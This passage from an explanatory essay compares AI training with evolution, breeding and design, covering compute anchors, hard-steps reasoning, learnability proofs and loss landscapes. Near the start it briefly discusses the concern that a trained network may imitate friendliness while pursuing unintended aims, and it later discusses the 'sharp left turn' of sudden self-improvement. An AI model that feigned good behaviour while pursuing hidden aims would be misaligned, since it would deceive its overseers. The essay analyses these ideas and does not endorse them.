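If AI is grown, a lack of understanding wouldn't stop a human-level AI from making its equal, which supports forecasts of rapid progress. But Yudkowsky and Soares warn that a network trained to behave well may acquire aims quite different from those its makers intended. They compare this to evolution, which favoured people who liked sweet food because it contained energy. People later invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides no energy.

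Yudkowsky and Soares think the comparison has limits. In their account, our ancestors' genes had room only for simple solutions, and the simplest way to make someone seem like a good friend was often to make them one. Gradient descent can store vast numbers of conversational patterns in a network, so it could produce one that imitates friendliness without being friendly. They therefore doubt that training AI systems in simulated tribes would give them human values.

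### People design the learner

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, rejected the comparison with evolution for a different reason. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), he compared the human genome to the code that engineers write, a person's learning during life to the training of a network, and an adult's thinking to the trained network. Engineers take the place of evolution in this comparison, so he called it "intelligent design, not evolution."

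The analogy Byrnes was attacking has three parts. First, people write an outer program that searches for an inner one. Second, the outer program does most of the design work, so people have no idea how the inner one operates. Third, the inner program is the finished intelligence and can work without the outer one. Byrnes thought any two of these might hold for a future human-level AI, but not all three. For example, he thought such an AI would probably keep learning while it worked, as people do, so the learning program would remain an essential part of it.

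He also proposed that automated search is better than human design for programs that run quickly enough for a computer to test them millions of times and are too complicated for people to write. For example, a program that recognises trucks in photographs can run thousands of times a second, and nobody could write down everything that trucks may look like. A learning algorithm meets neither condition, because it may have to run for weeks on a supercomputer and it works by a few general principles, such as expecting to see again what it has seen before.

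The time each test takes makes a large difference. If one test of a learning algorithm takes two weeks, a thousand tests in a row take about 38 years. A program that runs a thousand times a second completes a billion runs in under 12 days. Byrnes pointed out that people had invented all the well-known learning algorithms, and that automated search had only tuned settings within them, such as the learning rate or the number of layers.

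On this view, progress depends on better learning algorithms. Byrnes noted that nobody could have built GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, in 2015, because nobody had yet invented its architecture, the transformer. Such inventions are hard to forecast and could come suddenly. But if he is right, it would also be easier for an AI to design its equal, because it would have to understand only a fairly short learning program, not the billions of weights that program produces. Chiang's objection that brilliant people can't explain their own brilliance is weaker here, since nobody would have to explain a finished mind.

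However, what Byrnes calls "design" includes a lot of experimentation. He lists trial and error among the things engineers usually do, along with trying to understand the problem. If an engineer tries ten versions of a learning algorithm and keeps the best without knowing why it performed best, she has selected it, even though she wrote all the code.

The rule also depends on how long each test takes. Developers often shorten tests by trying ideas on small networks before they train a large one. If a small test takes five minutes, a thousand of them take three and a half days, which makes automated search much more attractive. The results may not carry over to the large network, though. Byrnes also assumed that people would write the learning algorithms, but AI systems now write some training code.

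Gradient descent has produced language models that can learn a new task from a few examples in their prompt, although nobody wrote a procedure for doing so. Byrnes acknowledged that GPT-3 could be called a learning algorithm in this sense, but didn't expect this kind of learning to be enough for human-level AI.

### Breeding or evolution?

AI training is more like breeding than wild evolution in one important way, because someone decides what counts as success. People who bred dogs from wolves chose which animals to keep and how those animals lived, and AI developers choose what text a network sees and which behaviour to reward. If the comparison is right, developers should be able to steer AI towards traits they want, as breeders made dogs friendlier to people.

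But a dog breeder starts with a wolf, which can already see, hunt and live in a group, while gradient descent starts with random numbers. And in the first stage of training, when a language model learns to predict text, the computer keeps correcting one network rather than choosing between rival variants, as a breeder would.

The analogy fits a later stage better. Developers often train a language model further by having it write several answers to the same problem. A checker scores them, and gradient descent makes the better kinds of answer more likely. The answers are the variants, and the checker applies the test. As breeding depends on the existing stock, this method depends on what the model can already do. If the model solves a problem one time in ten, a set of 16 answers has about an 81 per cent chance of including a correct one. If it succeeds one time in a thousand, the chance is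 only 1.6 per cent. When every answer fails, they all get the same pass-or-fail score, even if some came closer than others.

Tryon's rats suggest that a developer who rewards high scores on a programming test may get a better programmer, or just a model that has become good at that test. Checking the scores more carefully won't show which. Tryon's scores were accurate, and Searle still had to give the rats other tasks to tell the difference.

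The linguists van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro, in *The Darwinian mind of the machine* (2026), prefer to call training a very fast form of evolution. In their account, the random starting weights supply variation, each step of gradient descent is a small mutation, and the environment is human text. A network "survives" if it predicts the text well. They compare the architecture to a "digital genome" that limits what the network can become. To convey the time involved, they cite ChatGPT's estimate that a person would need about 2,855 years of continuous reading to finish GPT-3's training text.

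Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro have a particular reason for comparing training to evolution rather than learning. Some researchers say that language models disprove Noam Chomsky's theory that children are born with a universal grammar, since the models acquired language without one. That conclusion doesn't follow if training is more like the evolution of a species than the education of a child. The theory might even apply to the models. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro predict that a trained model should learn an unfamiliar human language from little data, but struggle with an invented one that breaks the rules of universal grammar.

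The analogy fits poorly with their own definition of evolution, which requires blind variation and selection in a population over many generations. Ordinary gradient descent has no population, and its changes aren't blind, because the computer calculates which changes will reduce the error. They also write that a model goes through more "generations" than all life on Earth has. That can't be right if a generation is one training step. GPT-3's training took roughly 100,000 steps, and bacteria that divide once a day go through as many generations in less than 300 years.

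For forecasting, the useful part of their argument is its emphasis on the environment. They compare a model trained only on text to a fish, which evolved in water and can't breathe air. A forecaster who accepts this would expect new abilities to depend on new kinds of data and tasks, not only on larger networks.

### Does human history predict a sudden jump?

Some forecasters expect AI training to produce something that suddenly improves itself, an event they call the "sharp left turn". They base this on human evolution, in which brains changed slowly for millions of years and then human abilities advanced very quickly by evolution's standards.

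Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the jump in human capabilities had a cause that AI training lacks. An animal learns all its life, but most of what it learns is lost when it dies, and only its genes pass to the next generation. Culture let humans pass on what they learned as well. Pope assumes that a brain makes two small updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. He calculates that if people pass on even one ten-thousandth of what they learn, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

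These numbers are rough, and an update in a brain may matter less than a change in the genes. But the argument holds as long as the gap between learning and evolution is very large. AI training has no such gap, because developers use most of their computing power to train the network itself, rather than running billions of steps of learning, discarding the result and then changing one setting.

They do train most new models from scratch, as Pope concedes. He replies that reusing the old work would save little, because each leading model uses much more computing power than the last. If every model uses ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together use about 11 per cent as much as the newest.

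Pope also quotes OpenAI's report on its 2023 language model, GPT-4. OpenAI predicted some aspects of the model's performance from smaller models that had used 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power. Natural selection can't make such predictions, and a breeder can make only rough ones, for a generation or so ahead. These predictions make training partly like design, but OpenAI's engineers could extend a regular trend without knowing how the network would produce its answers.

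He rejects the comparison with sweeteners for a related reason. Evolution never corrected our ancestors' learning as it happened, whereas developers can score a network's behaviour throughout its training. People today also learn from modern surroundings from birth, so their brains are not old ones put to a new use. These differences make the sugar story weaker evidence about AI, though a network can still satisfy a proxy without serving the purpose behind it.

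Pope thought very fast progress could still come from AI systems that contribute to AI research, or from systems that gather their own new training data. He expected either kind of speed-up to be less abrupt than the human one, and thought developers could study both in existing systems. Forecasters also cite evolution as evidence that a process without foresight can produce human-level intelligence, and his argument does not affect that use.

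## How much trial and error would it take to reach human-level intelligence?

Some forecasters infer that because natural selection produced people without a plan, engineers, who can plan, should be able to produce human-level AI. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared this to flight, since birds, bats and insects had shown that flying was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane. Chalmers gave the argument two premises, that evolution produced human intelligence by ordinary physical means, and that if evolution can do that, people probably can too, before long.

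In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2012) described two ways people use this argument. Some take evolution's success as a sign that workable designs for a mind are fairly easy to find by any method. This also requires an assumption about how clever engineers are, for which evolution provides no evidence. Others expect to repeat the search by running artificial evolution on fast computers, so they need to estimate how much computing it would take. Both groups assume that evolution didn't need extraordinary luck.

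### Observers see only the successes

We can't infer how hard it was for intelligence to evolve from the bare fact that we evolved. Even if intelligence appeared on only one in 10^1000 planets with life, it would still evolve somewhere in a big enough universe. The inhabitants of those planets would find that evolution had produced them, just as they would if intelligence evolved on nearly every planet with life. If it is that rare, engineers who wanted to repeat evolution would have to simulate on the order of 10^1000 planets to be reasonably sure of one success.

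How far this weakens the argument depends on an unsettled question about probability, which Shulman and Bostrom illustrate with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you had been picked at random from everyone who exists. Your chance of being in one of those rooms is 100% after heads but only 1% after tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101.

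Under the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence is also evidence for hypotheses with more people in them, so before you learn your room number, you should think tails 100 times as likely as heads. Learning the number cancels this out, leaving heads and tails equally likely.

The Self-Indication Assumption overwhelmingly favours the view that intelligence evolves fairly easily, because there would then be far more observers like us. But it does so almost regardless of the biology. It also implies that if you give any nonzero probability to the universe containing infinitely many observers like you, you should become certain that it does. Anyone who finds that hard to accept has to look for evidence in how intelligence evolved on Earth.

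### Crows, octopuses and locks

An ability that evolved only in our own ancestors could be a fluke, since we wouldn't be here without it. A fluke is much less likely if the ability also evolved separately in other animals. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses separately evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Crows split from our line about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty, with no training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Evolution apparently didn't need extraordinary luck to turn simple nervous systems into brains that can do such things.

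But all these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, so neurons may have been a fluke. None of the animals reached human-level intelligence, and evolution may not have been able to extend an octopus's way of thinking that far. The absence of a second species like ours is weak evidence either way, because people have driven many species extinct and taken the niche such a species would need.

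Earth took more than four billion years to produce people, and the Sun will probably make it uninhabitable in a little over a billion more. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter saw no reason why the time evolution typically needs should be close to the time a star keeps a planet habitable. If evolution usually needed much less time, people would probably have appeared earlier, so Carter concluded that it usually needs much more and that Earth was lucky. In his model, our ancestors had to pass several "hard steps", each of which would normally take longer than the planet's habitable lifetime.

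The economist Robin Hanson illustrated the consequences with an example about picking locks. Someone has an hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks would take, on average, from a hundredth of an hour to 100 hours each. Suppose we hear only about the rare people who succeed. In those cases the hard locks all take about the same time, perhaps 15 or 20 minutes each, even if one of them would normally take a million years. We therefore can't infer how hard each step was from the time between hard steps.

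The time left over at the end is evidence of how many hard steps there were. In the model, the chance of completing n hard steps by time t is proportional to t^n. People appeared after about 80 per cent of Earth's habitable time. If there were seven hard steps, about 21 per cent (0.8^7) of the planets that complete them all would do so that early. With 20 steps the figure is about 1 per cent, and with 100 it is about one in five billion. So there were probably not dozens of hard steps, though there could have been a few that were each extremely unlikely.

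Recent evolution looks easier. Seven hard steps spread over 4.5 billion years would be more than 600 million years apart on average, so two are very unlikely to fall within the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one hard step occurred in that period. The difficulty of recent evolution matters more for AI than the difficulty of the origin of life, because engineers already have computers and don't have to invent the cell.

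### Were there any hard steps?

The geomicrobiologist Dan Mills and colleagues question Carter's model in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025), proposing that there may have been no hard steps. In their account, Earth's surface was at first unsuitable for people and for some of the life forms that had to come before them. Conditions then changed in stages, each opening a new "window of habitability". Mills told Reuters that the necessary transitions "may not have been hard or unlikely in the available time" (quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *Intelligent Life May Be More Likely to Exist on Other Planets*).

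An evolutionary transition could happen late because it had to wait for the right conditions. For example, animals that breathe oxygen could not evolve until microbes had released enough of it into the air, which took hundreds of millions of years. Someone who knew only the dates might blame the delay on an improbable mutation. A transition that happened only once may also have been easy, if the first species to make it then kept others from doing the same.

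If Mills and colleagues are right, much of evolution's four billion years passed before conditions on Earth were suitable, a delay that engineers can avoid. Carter's coincidence also looks less strange, because the planet's history would have set the pace of evolution. But their proposal is an alternative explanation of the same dates, and the dates alone can't settle which explanation is correct. The proposal makes the evolutionary argument more plausible but doesn't show that human intelligence was likely to evolve.

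### Rerunning evolution on a computer

Even if evolution was not especially lucky, repeating it could take far too much computing power. Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much would be needed to simulate every nervous system that has existed. They assumed 10^19 insects with 100,000 neurons each, or 10^24 neurons, and multiplied by ten to include other animals. Simulating one neuron takes between about one operation a second, in models that lump many neurons together, and about ten billion, in very detailed ones. They concluded that a computer would have to perform between 10^31 and 10^44 operations a second to simulate a billion years of evolution in one year.

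The bottom of this range, 10^31, seems too low. Their least computationally demanding kind of model gives 10^25 neurons × 1 operation × 10^9, which is 10^34, a thousand times more. Even 10^31 was far out of reach. The fastest supercomputer of the time managed 10^16, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. At that rate, it would take about a century to get from 10^16 to 10^31.

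Engineers could need much less trial and error than evolution did if they selected better. Natural selection doesn't favour intelligence for its own sake, and a bigger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature. Much of the selection in our past improved immune systems and other things that an AI doesn't need, and lethal mutations keep recurring and have to be removed again. A breeder of programs could select directly for reasoning, with tests that get harder in small steps. Shulman and Bostrom thought that such improvements might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), but they found no good way to choose between these figures.

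The search may also take more computation than this. Evolution took place in the real world, whereas engineers would have to simulate a realistic one if simple test environments were inadequate. And if only one planet in a million produces intelligence, the expected amount of computation is a million times higher.

### Cotra's anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computing it would take to train a "transformative" AI with the methods of 2020, meaning one that could raise world economic growth from about 3 to about 30 per cent a year. This isn't quite the same as human-level AI. She based her estimates on several biological quantities, or anchors, and gave each a wide range around a median.

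| Anchor | Assumption | Median number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about 1,000 times the computing that a brain does from birth to age 32 | 10^27 |
| Neural network, short tasks | A network about as powerful as a brain learns from tasks that last seconds or minutes | 10^31 |
| Genome | The AI has about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 |
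| Neural network, medium tasks | The tasks last hours or days | 3 × 10^34 |
| Neural network, long tasks | The tasks typically last about a year | 10^38 |
| Evolution | Training takes as much computing as all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 |

For the lifetime anchor, Cotra assumed that a brain performs about 10^15 operations a second for a billion seconds, for a total of 10^24 operations. She multiplied this by about a thousand, partly because AI systems needed much more experience than people do. GPT-3, for example, had trained on the equivalent of about 100 lifetimes of reading.

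Most of the computation counted in Cotra's evolution anchor took place in the nervous systems of worms. She assumed that 10^21 tiny animals were alive at any time, each with a nervous system that performed about 10,000 operations a second. That makes 10^25 operations a second, or 10^41 over the 10^16 seconds since neurons appeared. Shulman and Bostrom's estimate is nearly the same under the model that requires the least computation. It assumes a computer running at 10^34 operations a second for a year, which performs about 3 × 10^41 operations.

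Cotra put most weight on the neural-network anchors. She doubted the lifetime anchor because companies could already afford a training run of nearly that size, and she thought they would have paid for one if it were enough. Allowing for this raised the median to about 10^28. She treated the evolution anchor as close to an upper limit, with about a 10 per cent chance that the true requirement was higher. *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report* (Sempere, 2022) argues that the evolution anchor could be wrong by many orders of magnitude, which makes it much less useful as a limit.

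AI companies seldom publish how much computation they use to train their largest models, so a figure for 2026 has to be estimated from hardware. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 4 × 10^25 operations in 2024. If a company in 2026 ran 250,000 chips for 100 days, and each chip performed 10^15 useful operations a second, the total would be about 2 × 10^27 operations. This is twice Cotra's first median for the lifetime anchor, about a five-thousandth of her figure for short tasks, and about one fifty-trillionth of the evolution anchor.

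Whatever level the AI systems of 2026 have reached, their developers needed far less computing than the evolution anchor assumes. Even a run a hundred times larger would fall short of it by a factor of several hundred billion. The comparison with Cotra's smaller anchors is less exact, because she estimated what the methods of 2020 would need and researchers have since improved them. Her framework also treats computing as a key bottleneck, as Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains. If developers run short of good data or reliable tests instead, an anchor measured in operations could be misleading.

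### What an intelligent selector saves

Gradient descent accounts for part of the gap between evolution and AI training because it computes the direction of each change. An intelligent selector can also choose which changes are worth testing. In the pessimistic case that Yudkowsky called a fizzle, w units of work improve a mind by only log(w). With base-2 logarithms, raising w from a million to a billion would increase the improvement only from about 20 to about 30.

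Yudkowsky took the steady pace of human evolution as evidence against a steep rise in difficulty. If natural selection didn't encounter one, an intelligent selector probably wouldn't either over the same stretch, since it could copy natural selection wherever it had no better idea. He added that farming, science and computers had made people far more capable without changing the design of their brains, and that an AI could also use its discoveries to improve its own hardware and algorithms. He left open how large the resulting gains would be.

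Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, put numbers on a simple version of this question. A searcher has many ideas to test, and a fraction r of them are useful. With probability β (beta) the searcher picks the best useful idea, and otherwise picks at random. The chance that the next test is of a useful idea is therefore

β + (1 − β) × r

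If one idea in a thousand is useful, a blind searcher (β = 0) needs 1,000 tests on average to find one. A searcher with β = 0.5 has a 50.05 per cent chance of success on each test and needs about two, so it is roughly 500 times as fast.

Better judgement gives a much smaller advantage over a rival that already has some. A searcher with a β of 0.9 can be at most nine times as fast as one with a β of 0.1, however rare useful ideas are. In Luuk's simulations, it was between 1.8 and 8.9 times as fast. Better judgement also didn't shorten the tests. When each test took 100 times as long, the time a perfect chooser needed to finish rose from 9.4 units to 902.

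By this measure, replacing blind mutation with even moderate judgement saves a great deal, more than replacing a good researcher with a better one. But the model requires a test for every idea. A designer who understood the problem well enough to predict results could skip many tests, and Luuk's limit of nine would not apply to her.

### Chaitin's model

In *Proving Darwin* (2012), the mathematician Gregory Chaitin compared design, evolution and exhaustive search in a mathematical model. An organism in this model is a computer program that prints a whole number and stops. The larger the number, the fitter the organism. A mutation is a random program that rewrites the organism. If the new organism prints a larger number, it replaces the old one. The goal is to print a number about as large as the largest that a program of N binary digits can print.

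Exhaustive search tries every program N bits long, which takes about 2^N steps. Design takes about N steps, and cumulative evolution takes between N² and N³. For N = 50, at one step a second, design would take 50 seconds (50 steps), evolution between 42 minutes and 35 hours (2,500 to 125,000 steps), and exhaustive search about 36 million years (about 10^15 steps). The formulas describe how the number of steps grows with N, so these figures are not exact counts.

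The difference between N and N² comes from the order of the tests. An organism can reach the goal if it contains the first N digits of omega, the probability that a random program will eventually stop. Chaitin's designer tests the digits in order, which takes one test per digit, or N in total. Random mutation has no such order. A mutation that tests digit number k has to specify k, and longer mutations are rarer, so it turns up roughly once in k tries or a little less often. The waits add up to at least about 1 + 2 + … + N, or N(N + 1) ÷ 2, which grows in proportion to N². Any extra waiting raises the total further, but it stays below N³.

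Even this designer knows only which digit of omega to test next, not what it will be. So she is a very efficient selector, like the woman who flips the switches on a lock one by one.

Chaitin's model also depends on an oracle, an imaginary device that can always tell whether a program will run for ever. Many mutated programs do, and the model has to reject them before it can compare the numbers that the others print. No program can always recognise them, and real evolution has no oracle. Printing large numbers is also very different from thinking. The model therefore gives no reason to expect that AI developers will beat natural selection by a factor of exactly N, or that building a mind takes N³ steps.

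The weakness of exhaustive search does carry over. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have lived on Earth. If each had tested a different combination, 10^40 tests would have covered all the settings of about 133 binary digits, while the human genome holds about six billion. So natural selection must have kept and built on partial successes, though it could still get stuck where no small change helps.

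### A proof that learning is intractable

Some critics think mathematics rules out any practical search. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, say they have proved that making human-like or human-level AI by learning from data is intractable. A problem is tractable if some method can solve it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of its size n, such as n² or n³. An intractable problem may be solvable in principle, but as it grows, it eventually takes too long for any computer to solve.

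Their proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who trains an AI on examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation, written as n binary digits, with something a person might do in it. To make her task easier, the authors give her error-free data and let her use any learning method, present or future. They also assume that thinking is a form of computation and that a suitable program exists within her memory limit, K.

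Her program has to do only slightly better than chance. Let B be the set of all possible behaviours and B_s the set of those that people might show in situation s. The program, A, succeeds if

probability that A's behaviour is in B_s ≥ |B_s| ÷ |B| + ε(n)

where |B| is the number of behaviours in B, and ε(n) (epsilon) is at least 1 ÷ n^d for some fixed d once n is large. Suppose there are two possible behaviours and people would show only one of them. Guessing succeeds half the time. With n = 100 and d = 2, Dr Ingenia's program needs to succeed only 50.01 per cent of the time. Her learning method doesn't even have to produce such a program on every attempt, as long as its chance of doing so isn't negligible.

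The proof supposes that she has a tractable method and uses it to solve another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Someone supplies pairs of data, x and y, where y is 0 or 1. They promise that either a small, efficient program can predict y perfectly from x, or no small program can do noticeably better than guessing. The task is to find out which.
2. Give the pairs to Dr Ingenia's method, treating x as the situation and y as the behaviour.
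3. Test the resulting program on new pairs. Repeat the whole process several times and keep the best result.
4. If the best program clearly beats guessing, a perfect predictor exists. If none does, there is almost certainly no such predictor, because her method would have found something better than chance.

Her method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. But Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly (the class NP). Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no fast method like hers can exist.

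### Which assumption does the proof need?

Nobody has proved that NP-hard problems have no fast solution, so calling this one intractable requires an unproved assumption, that NP is not contained in BPP. This assumption implies that P and NP are different. BPP is the class of problems that randomised algorithms can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. It is relevant because Dr Ingenia's method works from random samples and may sometimes fail, and the proof turns that method into a randomised algorithm of this kind.

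The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a different, more specific claim about 3-SAT, a standard logic problem in which a computer looks for values of n variables that satisfy a list of conditions. The hypothesis is that the worst-case time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with n. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026 with a computer-checked proof, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), based on an algorithm that one of its AI models had found. These algorithms take less than exponential time, but that doesn't make them polynomial. P versus NP therefore remains open, and the refutation doesn't affect the assumption behind van Rooij and colleagues' theorem.

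The refutation does remove one possible support for their claim that any attempt to scale up to human-level situations will necessarily consume an "astronomical" amount of time and data. NP-hardness doesn't imply any particular rate of growth. Researchers used to get one by assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and they can no longer do that. A problem that takes 2^√n steps is intractable, because 2^√n eventually outgrows every fixed power of n. But for n = 400 it takes only about a million steps, whereas a problem that takes 2^n steps would need about 10^120.

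### Does the proof apply to human behaviour?

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a more serious problem in the second step of the proof. Dr Ingenia's method is supposed to learn from human behaviour, but the proof gives it data from any source that a computer can sample quickly. A method that works on human behaviour may fail on such data. Van Rooij and colleagues have shown only that learning from every such source is intractable, and computer scientists already knew that no tractable method was likely to do that.

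If the proof worked, the same reasoning would show that no program can learn to recognise the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, yet programs learned to do this well more than a decade ago. It would even rule out learning to tell whether a picture is brighter or darker than average grey, which is trivial. The proof's hard cases, like the sequences Legg built to defeat a given predictor, come from a source that need not resemble anything in ordinary life.

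Human behaviour is highly structured. A chess player's moves follow the rules of chess, and a speaker's sentences mostly follow a grammar. A learning method can exploit such patterns, as image-recognition networks exploit how nearby parts of a picture tend to belong together. To repair the proof, someone would have to define human-like behaviour precisely and then show that it is hard to learn, even for a method well suited to it.

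One might object that people can carry out any algorithm, including those that scramble messages beyond recovery, but Guerzhoy doubts that they can do this in their heads. If they use pen and paper, their written steps could become part of the data and make learning easier. If a secret key is missing from the data, nobody can learn to predict the coded messages, but we learn little about human intelligence from that. Fortnow argues in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* that machine learning copes with complex systems partly by using probability to treat what it can't calculate as random.

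Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved human behaviour intractable to learn, not that he has shown it is easy. Some writers still rely on the theorem. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) presents it as making human-level cognition "mathematically impossible" within a computational framework. Van Rooij and colleagues make a weaker claim, since they accept that such cognition is possible in principle.

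Children are hard to reconcile with any repaired version of the proof. They learn to behave like people within about 20 years, from limited experience, with a brain that grew from about 750 megabytes of genetic information. Evolution took a very long time to find that information, so van Rooij and colleagues could answer that the hard part of the search was over before the child was born. If so, the amount of trial and error needed depends on how hard it is to find a good learner, which their theorem doesn't measure.

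A human-level AI also doesn't have to behave like a person, as long as it can do the same intellectual work. Dr Ingenia has only examples of what people do, whereas a developer can also score an AI on whether its program runs or its proof is correct. AlphaGo Zero became the best Go player this way, without any examples of human play. The theorem does not cover this kind of trial and error.

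## When does selection run into a dead end?

A search that developers can afford may still stop short of its goal. The woman with the faulty gauge reached 19 points out of 20 and could get no further by flipping one switch at a time, however long she kept trying. Selection can get stuck in four ways:

- It reaches a local optimum, as the woman with the gauge did.
- It runs out of variation, so the variants no longer differ in ways that selection can build on.
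- It follows a proxy that has parted from the goal.
- It yields a product that works, but that nobody understands well enough to improve.

### A trap with ten switches

Suppose a machine has ten switches. Its score is the number switched on, except that it scores 11 when all ten are off. At each step, a searcher tries flipping each switch on its own and keeps the flip that raises the score most. If she starts with one switch on, turning it off raises the score from 1 to 11, so she finds the best setting at once. If she starts with two on, turning one off lowers the score to 1, while turning on a third raises it to 3. She turns on the third, then a fourth, and ends with all ten on and a score of 10.

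She reaches the top only if she starts with no switches on or exactly one, which covers 11 of the 1,024 possible starts. She would do even worse if she made the first improvement she came across, because with one switch on, all ten flips raise the score and nine of them lead away from the top.

She could start again from a random setting whenever she got stuck, but she would need about 93 starts on average. Most climbs take more than 50 tests, so she would make roughly 5,000 tests. Trying all 1,024 settings in turn would be quicker. Flipping two switches at a time would have got her past the faulty gauge, but it doesn't help here, because from the setting with all ten on, only flipping all ten at once raises the score. Someone who knew the scoring rule would simply turn all ten off.

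### A climb that takes too long

A search can also fail where there are no traps. In *Computational complexity is an ultimate constraint on evolution* (*Genetics*, 2019), the computer scientist Artem Kaznatcheev proved that on some landscapes natural selection can't carry a population to a nearby peak in any reasonable time. Biologists had usually assumed that it gets there quickly.

One of his landscapes has a single peak. In a version with six switches, all off at the start, the best setting has only the last two on. Two flips would reach it, each raising the score, but a searcher who always makes the flip with the largest gain takes 14. She first spends six flips reaching the best setting of the first four switches, then turns on the last two. This changes which settings of the first four score well, so she spends six more flips undoing her first six.

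Each extra pair of switches doubles the length of the walk and adds two steps, so the length goes 2, 6, 14, 30 and so on. With 120 switches, the walk is 2^61 − 2 steps long, or about 2.3 × 10^18. At one step a second, it would take about five times the age of the universe. *Binary constraints on one additional variable can create exponential ascents* (2026) traces the doubling trick to Klee and Minty, who in the 1970s built a cube on which one climbing rule visits every corner before reaching the top.

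A searcher with better judgement would notice the two-step shortcut, but some landscapes have no shortcut. In *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three*, Kaznatcheev and Volgering (2026) joined groups of eight switches in a chain, with each group affecting only its neighbours. From a certain starting point, every uphill path is exponentially long, so no rule for choosing among single improvements can make the climb short. Yet computer scientists can solve problems with such sparse connections quickly by using their knowledge of how the parts are connected instead of climbing.

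A population on a landscape like this can always find another improvement, so it is never stuck in the usual sense. Kaznatcheev thinks this could explain why bacteria in a long-running laboratory experiment have kept getting fitter, by smaller and smaller amounts. But Srivastava, Bank and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation*, advise against drawing conclusions about nature from his proofs. The models greatly simplify evolution, and nobody knows whether such landscapes are common in nature, a question Kaznatcheev also leaves open. His result does show that a search may never reach the top even if its score keeps rising.

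### Are real landscapes full of traps?

The landscapes that biologists have measured are rough but often passable. In one early experiment, five mutations in one enzyme together made *E. coli* bacteria much more resistant to an antibiotic. The mutations could occur in 120 orders, and resistance rose at every step in only 18. More recent studies cover hundreds of thousands of variants. In one, the landscape of an enzyme called DHFR had many peaks, but evolution could reach almost all the high ones by uphill paths from the same very large region.

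Allowing more kinds of change can open a way around an obstacle. If each position in a gene can hold four letters instead of two, a variant that no single mutation could improve may gain one that does. But Srivastava and colleagues describe model fitness landscapes on which adding letters created more uphill paths to the highest peak, yet made populations less likely to reach it.

Deep learning researchers have a stronger version of this argument, because their networks have so many adjustable numbers, called weights. Where the error has no slope, it may curve up or down in each direction, and gradient descent is trapped only if it curves up in all of them. If each direction were an independent coin toss, the chance of that would be one in 1,024 for ten weights and practically zero for the 405 billion in Llama 3.1. Most flat points would then be saddles, which curve up in some directions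 and down in others, like a mountain pass.

The directions aren't really independent, but Dauphin and colleagues (2014) reached a similar conclusion using the physics of random landscapes. In *Identifying and Attacking the Saddle Point Problem in High-Dimensional Non-Convex Optimization*, they argued that flat points with a high error are nearly always saddles, and that true minima mostly have errors close to the lowest possible. The small networks they examined fitted this pattern.

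A saddle slows training without stopping it for good. Suppose the error near some point is x² − y². At x = 0 and y = 0 the slope is zero, so a network exactly there would not move. If y is 0.001 instead, gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 multiplies y by 1.2 at each step, so after 38 steps y is about 1 and the network has moved away from the saddle.

However, a large number of weights isn't enough to rule out traps. In *Spurious Local Minima Are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Safran and Shamir (2018) studied networks that learn to imitate another network of the same size. They proved that true local minima exist for networks with 6 to 20 artificial neurons, even when each neuron has many weights. In their experiments, training often ended in one of these minima. This became much rarer when they added one or two more neurons than the task required, so spare capacity seems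 to help. Erden and Faltings (2025), in *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation*, likewise say that networks need many more weights than the task requires so that gradient descent can escape poor minima.

More recent work suggests that some apparent traps are very gentle slopes. In *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) found that training often leads small networks into long channels where the error keeps falling, but extremely slowly. These channels look like local minima unless researchers examine them closely. As with Kaznatcheev's landscapes, progress continues but may be too slow to matter.

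Local minima are therefore a weak reason to expect the training of large networks to fail. But this argument applies only to weights, which a computer can change by tiny amounts in billions of directions at once. Changing a network's architecture or training code is more like flipping a switch, and there is usually no slope to follow.

### When variation runs out

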